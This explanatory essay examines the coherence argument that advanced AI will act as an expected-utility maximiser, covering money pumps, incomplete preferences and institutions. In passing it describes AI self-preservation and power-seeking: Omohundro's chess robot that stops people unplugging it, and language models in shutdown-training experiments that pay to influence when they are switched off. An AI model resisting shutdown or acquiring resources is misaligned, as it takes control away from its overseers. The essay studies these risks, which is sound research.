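# Incoherent institutions and the coherence argument for goal-directed AI

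## The coherence argument and the objection from institutions

The coherence argument comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value, because a system that acts in any other way can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Omohundro (2007) gave an early version in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later developed it. The argument matters for safety because a machine that maximises one thing seems likely to gather resources and resist being switched off.

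Legislatures, agencies, companies and markets often fail the consistency tests on which the coherence argument relies. One ministry may subsidise tobacco farmers while another campaigns against smoking, and a company may reverse its strategy with each new chief executive. Yet such institutions still fight wars, build cities and set the terms on which everyone else lives. Whether that damages the argument depends on which part of it is in question.

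### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent, which can be a person, a firm or a program, by its preferences. They write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B when it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B when it likes A at least as much as B. Indifference here means liking two options exactly equally, so that any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two taxi firms at the same fare will choose either firm if it offers a one-cent discount.

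A utility function assigns each outcome a number, such that the agent always picks the option with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, what counts is expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Yudkowsky (2017) gives an example with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. A stranger offers to take an apple from them in exchange for a coin toss that yields an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's 1, so the person should trade. Only the ratios between the utilities matter in this example, so doubling all of them would not change any choice.

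Many sets of preferences don't fit any such function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit one exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Below, pA + (1−p)C means a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options, if only as equals. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
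- Transitivity: rankings carry over. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking alone. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 for which pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.

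An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has axiom coherence. Completeness is the easiest axiom to take for granted. A person torn between two careers may stay torn when one employer adds a little to the salary, which shows that the person doesn't rank the two careers, even as equal. There is a separate dispute about whether such preferential gaps expose an agent to losses.

### Paying to go in circles

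The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. The simplest case is a preference cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A and ten dollars, and will pay a dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | $10 |
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
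| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

The agent preferred what it received in every trade, but it is back where it began with three dollars less, which makes this a money pump. Seven more trades would leave it holding C with no money. No utility function could describe the agent's preferences, because the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

The example assumes that the agent considers each offer without anticipating later ones. An agent that could foresee the whole series might stop partway, so philosophers have designed other series of offers that exploit an agent with cyclic preferences even when it looks ahead. Such an agent can also lose without anyone exploiting it. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto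 than in Berkeley, and who therefore keeps driving around the bay. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the AI and mathematics website Arbital, describes a similar traveller who pays $50 for each taxi ride, or $150 a lap.

These agents follow a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards than another it could have taken, and better off in no respect. The definition also covers agents that never state a circular preference. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three, so if she values apples at all, she would have been better off not trading.

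The money pump for independence is built on a pattern of choice that economists call the Allais paradox. Offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, choosing the certain million requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and choosing the 45% gamble requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same inequality reversed.

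To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky adds a switch, initially set to the $1 million option. A coin toss decides whether the player gets nothing or goes on to receive whichever option the switch is then set to. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the game continues after the toss, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. The player has then paid two cents to end up with the switch where it started. If the toss ends the game instead, the player has paid one cent for nothing.

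These demonstrations address cyclic preferences and independence, but not completeness or continuity. Yudkowsky himself describes them as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

### From losses to goals

Earlier theorists, Omohundro observed in his 2007 talk, began with a list of axioms and asked rational people to agree to them. An AI system that evolved in some complicated way has agreed to nothing. He thought it a much stronger argument to show that a system which breaks the axioms will pay for it. With that change, the reasoning runs as follows:

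1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, and others can exploit it.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore behave as if they maximise expected utility.
4. Systems that behave in this way will pursue goals, and for almost any goal they will seek resources and protect themselves.

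Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses "exploitation" to mean a loss of resources with no compensating benefit, judged by the system's own values. He supports the second step by contrasting evolution with self-improvement. He once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Birds had not evolved around shiny bumpers, so natural selection had never removed the flaw. Rivals in a market likewise punish only the mistakes that somebody is exploiting at the time. Omohundro argues that an AI system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible vulnerability, including ones nobody has found yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all, provided the repairs did not take too many resources.

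Arbital's version is more guarded. Perfect consistency takes more computing power than any real agent has, so the article predicts only that people will be unable to name, in advance, a large inconsistency in an advanced system. The system would need little computing power to remove an inconsistency simple enough for a person to foresee, and would benefit from removing it if it were large. The article also allows that some minds may be designed in ways that avoid the pressure to become consistent, and that some inconsistencies may do too little damage for any process to remove them.

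The last step of the argument is the alarming one. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that advanced systems will develop certain tendencies, which he calls "drives", unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He gives the example of a robot built to play chess. It can't win games while it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More hardware would help it win more games, so it will try to get more hardware. The robot would do this without malice, and even if its programmer hadn't foreseen it.

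There is a gap between the third step and the fourth. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) sets out an objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. So we learn nothing about what a system will do from learning that it maximises expected utility.

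Grace accepts the logic but replies that probabilities matter more than logical possibility. If the creature has real preferences and they conflict, it has a reason to change, even if an observer could interpret its twitching as rational. She expects such changes to lead, on average, to a less wasteful version of what the creature already wanted, which would make it more goal-directed. This makes the argument a claim about pressure rather than a proof, and the pressure may be slight. Grace notes that humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary from the research group for which Grace writes, lists four conditions for the pressure to have any effect: the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to give it priority, treats the loss as a reason to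 become consistent, and is able to alter its own preferences.

### Two readings of the objection

In 2007 Omohundro himself compared resource-hungry AI to American corporations, which have a mandate to maximise profit. A year later he remarked that when an agent is made of many parts, irrationality in the whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. Both remarks can be true of the same company. The second also applies to much larger bodies, such as electorates and markets. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every voter's preferences are consistent, and a market of consistent traders need not have a utility function.

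People draw two different conclusions from this. One is that power does not require coherence. If firms and states grew strong under fierce competition while remaining inconsistent, then inconsistent systems can evidently survive competition, and very capable AI need not converge on a single goal. That would undermine the second step of the argument. In the forum version of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), Grace points to large and powerful systems that already act towards goals and seek power, though people "do not assume that they are coherent". Sohl-Dickstein (2023) goes further with what he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently. He reasons that acting only to maximise a utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

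A single powerful but incoherent institution refutes the claim that power requires coherence. It is much weaker evidence against Grace's claim about pressure. A legislature with cyclic votes may have nobody in a position to notice the cycle, and it cannot rewrite its members' preferences, but a program that edits its own code might be able to detect its inconsistencies and rewrite its preferences. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) also lists two reasons other than coherence to expect goal-directed AI: such systems are economically valuable, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it.

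Harm does not require coherence either. A state can ruin a province through policies that no single goal explains, so the prospect that a powerful AI system will be incoherent should not reassure us much. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub proposes setting coherence aside and asking how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings. In an online discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader set out, premise by premise, the argument that incoherence should reassure us. It assumes that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent planner. Someone replied that the argument, in that form, was obviously wrong, and it is hard to disagree. But the reconstruction is unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who concludes only that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is unlikely. Anthropic, which makes the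 Claude models, treats unpredictable and self-undermining behaviour as a separate way for AI to fail.

Someone can reject both one reason for fear, that capable AI must end as a single-minded optimiser, and one reason for relief, that an inconsistent system cannot do much damage.

### Four properties that come apart

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four properties: satisfying the axioms, being impossible to exploit, pursuing a single goal, and having large effects. Shah's twitching creature satisfies the axioms but has no recognisable goal. A gambler who wants only money but chooses as most people do in the Allais case pursues a single goal and violates the independence axiom. An agent with a preference cycle loses nothing until it encounters the trades that exploit the cycle, whether through another agent or its environment. An agent with flawless preferences can still be exploited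 through a lie, since money pumps are only one form of exploitation, and a rare one.

Large effects are the most independent of the four, since an earthquake has them without having preferences. "Force" here means the size of a system's effects on the world, whether or not they serve one goal. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, expanding into textiles one week and cutting all but the central business the next. She uses the example to show that incoherence wastes effort, and the company does get less far towards any one goal than a steadier rival would. But it still has force, because it hires and dismisses textile workers.

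Researchers have measured three different things under the name "coherence". The first is axiom coherence. The second, single-goal coherence, is the degree to which an entity's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one fixed, self-consistent set of goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines the third, error-incoherence, as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is extremely coherent by this third measure.

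## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

The coherence argument starts from the claim that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy. Writers on AI safety often credit this claim to a family of "coherence theorems". In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves it. His main objection concerned the completeness axiom, which an agent violates if it has preferential gaps, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Such an agent has no utility function, but Thornley argued that nothing forces it to lose anything it values.

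### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about trades or losses, so it takes a further argument to show that an agent will suffer for breaking an axiom. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

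The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument requires. A policy specifies what an agent will do after each observation it might make. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to every circumstance.

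Suppose it will either rain or be sunny. The first policy yields a utility of 10 in rain and 0 in sun, the second yields 0 in rain and 10 in sun, and the third yields 4 in both. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives an expected utility of 5 in either weather, which dominates the third policy. If p is the probability of rain, the third policy could be best only if 4 ≥ 10p and 4 ≥ 10(1−p), which means p would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. So no probability of rain makes the third policy the best choice.

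This calculation needs a number for every policy in every circumstance, and an agent can supply those numbers only if it can rank all the outcomes. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and transitivity, and does not cover an agent with gaps in its preferences. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities instead of a single utility function. The agent prefers one option to another when its expected utility is higher under every member of the set, and has a gap when members of the set rank the two differently.

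In 2007, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility directly from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley replied that Omohundro had ignored completeness and continuity, and had treated a ban on preference cycles as if it were transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C, has no preference cycle and still violates transitivity.

Rohin Shah thought Thornley had overstated his case, and offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If it never loses money on a series of moves that returns it to its starting state, its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Shah acknowledged that this assumes completeness, since the agent names a price for every pair of states, but he saw nothing wrong with summarising a theorem in English without listing every assumption. He also pointed out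 that he had earlier made much the same objection as Thornley, writing that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all. The two agreed about the mathematics, but it remained an open question whether a capable agent has any reason to make its preferences complete.

### The sweetening test

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways, and that we can distinguish them by slightly improving one of the options. This is a reply to the view that any agent's preferences are automatically complete, because an agent offered two options has to do something, and whatever it does might count as its ranking.

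If someone is indifferent between two taxi firms, a one-cent discount settles the choice. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after the seller adds a dollar bill to the egg. A person who still has no preference has a preferential gap between the two. Decision theorists call a small improvement, like the added dollar, a sweetening and a small worsening a souring.

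The test also ties completeness to behaviour. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who published a book on money pumps in 2022, observed that if gaps didn't resist sweetening and souring, it would be hard to tell a gap from indifference by how an agent behaves. An agent could then replace every indifference with a gap and be no easier to exploit.

### Two pumps for completeness

That resistance to small changes seems to expose an agent to losses. Let A be the egg, B the album, A− the egg minus a dollar, and A+ the egg plus a dollar. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the three. It starts with the egg and knows which swaps are coming.

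| | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Keep A, or swap it for B | Keep A, or swap it for B |
| Node 2, after a swap | Keep B, or swap it for A− | Keep B, or swap it for A+ |
| Losing path | Swap twice and end with A− | Keep A at node 1 |
| What was available | A | A+ |

In the souring pump, the agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may swap the egg for the album at node 1. It also has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it may swap again at node 2. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album, valuing them equally, would prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so it would refuse the second swap.

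In the sweetening pump, the agent may keep the egg at node 1, since it doesn't prefer the album. Two swaps would have given it the egg and a dollar. The agent loses nothing it already had, but keeping the egg is also a dominated strategy because it passes up a sure gain.

In the pump for cyclic preferences, the agent preferred what it received in every trade. In these two pumps, the agent may take the losing path but is equally free not to, so philosophers call them non-forcing. An exploiter who tries the souring pump may end up trading an album for an egg. Yudkowsky thought the freedom to take the losing path was enough to make the agent exploitable. In a comment on Thornley's essay, he proposed to swap any unranked goods in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, and he didn't expect an agent with no preference to object.

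### A policy that blocks the pumps

Thornley replies that such an agent can avoid exploitation, without acting against its preferences, by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for the album, B, will then refuse to swap the album for A−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

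To show that the policy never requires a choice against a preference, Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can use backward induction. Backward induction means working out what it would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there to the first. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It will go on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. The policy could require a choice against a preference only if Y were worse than X, so that the policy ruled Y out, and Z were worse than Y, so that taking Z went against a preference. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on.

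The argument that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation depends heavily on the assumption that they have foresight. One commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but has two pennies fewer than if it had taken A at once. Thornley answered that an agent able to look ahead would see that taking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would take A. If it couldn't look ahead, he would blame the loss on its ignorance, not its preferences. That is a fair explanation of the loss, but few agents, human or artificial, know their future offers in advance.

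Philosophers discuss a related idea called the Caprice rule. It lets an agent choose arbitrarily where its preferences have gaps, provided that some consistent way of filling all the gaps would support every choice it makes. Swapping A for B and then B for A− breaks this rule. To support both swaps, B would have to be at least as good as A, and A− at least as good as B. That would make A− at least as good as A, but the agent prefers A to A−.

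Thornley's policy depends only on what the agent has already turned down, so on its own it doesn't prevent the sweetening pump, where the agent goes wrong before turning anything down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) deals with both pumps through a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which has the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable among those still open and wasn't already worse than another plan at an earlier point. In the sweetening pump, keeping A is a worse plan than swapping twice, so the agent never adopts it. The agent may still swap once and stop at the album.

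Petersen proved that an agent following this rule can't be forced into a sure loss and never accepts one voluntarily or passes up a sure gain. The result holds whether outcomes are known or uncertain. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycles in which at least one step is a strict preference. Agents that use backward induction do need the extra condition about earlier plans, since Petersen found cases in which they go wrong without it. His proofs put no limit on the number of choices or options, so they address the suspicion of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that Thornley's examples worked only because they were so small.

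### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson thinks that rational preferences must be complete, and he designed a money pump that doesn't rely on the agent's arbitrary choices. The agent again starts with the egg. A−− is the egg minus two dollars, and B− is the album minus one dollar. The agent has a preferential gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
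|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ends with A− | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It ends with A−− | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It ends with B | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | It ends with B− | It keeps A |

The agent reasons backward from the last offer in the table. At offer 4 it can't rank A and B−, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to B, so a cautious agent accepts. Because it would accept offer 3, its choice at offer 2 is between A−− and B, which it also can't rank. Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg that it could have kept by refusing all four.

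Thornley's policy stops this at offer 4. An agent that has turned down the album will not then take the album less a dollar, so it keeps the egg, and the reasoning that led it to pay at offer 1 no longer holds. Gustafsson would call this policy irrational, because one of his premises is that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still obtain. The agent can no longer get the album it refused, and letting that album influence the next choice is like finishing a bad meal because the bill is already paid.

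This has some force as a view about rationality but is less persuasive as a prediction about machines. Two agents with the same preferences and options may behave differently because of what each has turned down, but that harms neither of them and protects both from exploitation. A developer who wanted a system that couldn't be pumped would have no reason to reject the policy for depending on past choices. If the case for completeness fails, Gustafsson's defences of transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom also weaken because they assume completeness, though his pumps against preference cycles and the Allais pattern do not.

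### Whether the gaps last

Yudkowsky also objected that nobody can exploit a rock, since it has no preferences, and he asked Thornley for an example of something powerful that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies without having a utility function. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison because an observer can treat it as indifferent between everything, and so as having complete preferences. He told Yudkowsky to imagine an agent as powerful as he liked, with a gap between B and both A and A−. Someone else suggested an agent that follows Thornley's policy and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. If such an agent were as intelligent as a maximiser, it isn't obvious how the maximiser would beat it. But nobody in the exchange could name a working system of this kind.

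Critics also doubted that an agent with incomplete preferences differs much from a utility maximiser. If it breaks every tie by a fixed rule, such as always taking the egg over the album, its choices may be the same as those of an agent that prefers eggs. One commenter thought that Thornley's agent differed only slightly from a maximiser. Thornley granted this for an agent with a single gap in its preferences, but said that an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently. An agent also needn't break ties by a fixed rule. Offered two eggs, A and A+, and the album, B, it may take B today and A+ tomorrow. It can't be indifferent between B and each of the eggs, because it prefers A+ to A.

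In the same exchange, Thornley also conceded that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without much understanding of it, may well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. But he denied that money pumps would turn a powerful agent into a maximiser if it didn't start out as one.

On this last point, Wentworth argued that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the gaps in its preferences close immediately instead of gradually. He added that an agent with such gaps resembles a committee whose members could gain by trading with each other.

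Petersen had anticipated part of this objection. He imagined a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it might go for the water if it were put back at the start. An agent that discovers options it had never thought of is a harder case. Some gaps in its preferences can close in practice, because it must avoid anything worse than what it has already passed up. Petersen proved that this process has a limit. If the options fall into several classes, with every option comparable to the others in its own class and to none outside it, the agent remains free to choose between the best options in different classes, however many choices it faces.

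For the coherence argument, Wentworth's point seems to me hard to dismiss and yet limited.

Once the agent has chosen a plan, its behaviour will fit some utility function. Before it chooses, nobody can predict which one, and the agent has no reason to pay for one plan over another.

That last feature matters most for the problem of switching off an AI system. Wentworth worried that an agent might decide at the outset whether its off button would be pressed, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen answered that an agent with a preferential gap between being shut down early and late has no reason to give up anything to change the odds. He accepted that this alone doesn't guarantee that the agent would let people switch it off. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions, and Petersen had not yet worked out how his own rule would combine with them.

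### Bales on exploitation and prediction

The philosopher Adam Bales, also writing in 2023, divided the coherence argument into three premises and rejected all of them: that an exploitability argument supports each axiom (exploitability), that advanced AI will not be exploitable (avoidance), and that knowing an AI system maximises expected utility helps people predict its behaviour (informativeness). Unlike Thornley, he suspected that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, and he considered the argument for continuity the weak point.

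Gustafsson's example of broken continuity is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. This person would also pay a penny to have two bars instead of one. They will therefore pay a penny to exchange a gamble between two bars and death for two bars for certain, however small the risk of death. When the risk is tiny, the penny is almost certainly wasted, but the loss is never guaranteed, because the penny might have saved their life. Gustafsson himself calls this only almost a money-pump argument.

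Bales doubted that advanced AI would avoid preferences that violate continuity. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to some kinds of suffering would have such preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats them as desirable. Non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity because they allow some outcomes to outweigh any quantity of others.

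Bales argued that protecting an AI system from money pumps has smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than it seems to. The system may never encounter a money pump, and it would still be vulnerable to fraud and force. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that could have gone into improving its reasoning about finance, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable unless the system describes the world coarsely.

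The most interesting drawback Bales raises concerns Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems will repair their own flaws. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To remove the cycle, it must drop one of these preferences. Suppose it reverses the last, so that the successor prefers A to C and will pay to get A instead of C. The first system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying for a worse outcome, provided the first system cares about the outcomes themselves and not about who brings them about. A system with inconsistent preferences may therefore have reason to keep them. Bales allowed that competition and design would still push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

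Informativeness fails because, as Shah had argued, any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back seems to have cyclic preferences. But there is no cycle if they value a banana at noon above an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock above a banana at one, and an apple at two above a carrot at two. Shah's construction for the twitching creature works for any behaviour if the utility function assigns 1 to every complete history of observations and actions that the behaviour could produce and 0 to every other history. It covers both the victim of a money pump and an agent that settles its gaps at random. This doesn't contradict Thornley, whose claim concerns an agent's preferences between the options it faces. But we can't predict anything from the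 fact that an agent maximises expected utility until someone limits what its utility function can be about. Bales suggested that researchers might find such limits by studying current training methods, or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple goals. Either way, the prediction would rest mostly on evidence about the system's goals, and the axioms would add little.

### Training agents to have gaps

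If gaps in preferences are safe, a designer might want them, because they could remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested such a proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. The agent would try to do as well as possible in a run of ten steps or a run of twenty, but would have no preference between a run of ten and a run of twenty.

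If the agent were indifferent between a short run and a long one, adding a single coin to the long run would make it prefer that run, and it would then have a reason to delay its shutdown. If it instead has a gap in its preferences between the two runs, it can still lack a preference after the coin is added.

The training method penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length at random and pursuing its goal well whichever length comes up. Neutrality measures how close the agent is to choosing each available length with equal probability, and usefulness measures how well it pursues its goal given the length. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to navigate gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes, and found that the agents became both useful and neutral.

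*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. The reinforcement learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm, than agents trained with an ordinary reward when tested in new mazes. The language models came close to the maximum on both measures.

Cullen and colleagues then tested the language models on a new kind of task, in which a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. A model with the intended gap should decline. The average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which accepting was the model's most likely answer fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. Another version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers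 four language models. Their share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than that of models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where the model stood to gain little by interfering.

These are real changes in behaviour, but a 0.30 probability of paying is still well above zero. Choosing lengths at random doesn't establish a gap either, since an indifferent agent might do the same. The tests with costs are closer to the sweetening test, because they check whether a model will give something up to get one length rather than another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score judges performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that shuts down early half the time can therefore score as fully useful, even if its owner would have got much more from it had it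 kept running.

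## Markets and unanimity committees as systems without a utility function

Wentworth's comparison between a committee and an agent with gaps in its preferences comes from his earlier essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), which argued that a financial market can be very hard to exploit and still have no utility function. By 2023 he had changed his mind, and expected the members of a market or committee to sign contracts that would give the group a utility function. If his earlier view is right, markets are powerful systems that competition has not pushed towards a single goal. The later view implies that a market's members have a reason to turn it into a utility maximiser, so anyone who holds that view has to explain why this process is still incomplete.

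### The pizza committee

A committee of two shares one pizza and accepts a swap only if it makes neither member worse off. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It has a preferential gap between the two and deals with it by keeping the pizza it has.

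Nobody can take money from this committee by leading it through a series of paid swaps that ends where it began. Both members would be worse off, with the same pizza and less money, so at least one of them would have vetoed a swap along the way.

Wentworth's claim is more general. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycle, some unanimity committee has the same preferences. To build the committee, draw an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. Because there are no cycles, it is possible to arrange all the options in a line with every arrow pointing forwards. An option's place in the line can then serve as its utility for one member. For the pizzas, two lines will do:

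- plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both
- plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both

The first member vetoes a swap from mushroom to pepperoni, and the second vetoes the reverse. With more options, each unranked pair may need its own two members, one to veto the swap in each direction. Every member approves swaps that follow an arrow and vetoes swaps that go against one, so the committee approves exactly the swaps that the agent prefers.

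The smallest number of members that can do this is the order dimension of the preferences. It is one for an agent with an ordinary utility function and two for the pizza committee. Someone who prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more would need a committee with one member for each available topping. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

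The construction treats an agent that prefers A to B and B to C as also preferring A to C. If the agent can't rank A against C, its preferences contain no cycle, but no committee of this kind matches it, because members who all prefer A to B and B to C will also all prefer A to C. Wentworth also left out gambles, and called the extension to uncertainty "a wide-open problem". One reader thought unanimity was too strong a description of how minds make decisions, and suggested that only the members strong enough to block a given decision have to agree to it, which is also true of most organisations.

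### Wealth as hidden state

Wentworth used committees mainly to explain path dependence, where a system's choices depend on how it reached its present position. He imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent until "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are treated as different states. The traveller can't swap one for the other, so has no preference between them. The traveller's last stop is a hidden state, which affects behaviour but can't be observed from the present position alone.

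In a market, the distribution of wealth plays this role. Suppose that two traders, Alice and Bob, own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. If a trader has p peppers and m mushrooms, their utilities are:

Alice: 2 ln p + ln m

Bob: ln p + 2 ln m

An outsider offers the market 45 peppers for 50 mushrooms, which would leave it with 145 peppers and 50 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the decision is hers, and her utility changes by

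2 ln(145/100) + ln(50/100) = 0.743 − 0.693 = +0.05

so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, his utility changes by

ln(145/100) + 2 ln(50/100) = 0.372 − 1.386 = −1.01

so the market refuses. The goods and the offer are the same in both cases. A utility function for the market as a whole, based only on how many peppers and mushrooms it holds, would have to rank 145 and 50 both above and below 100 and 100.

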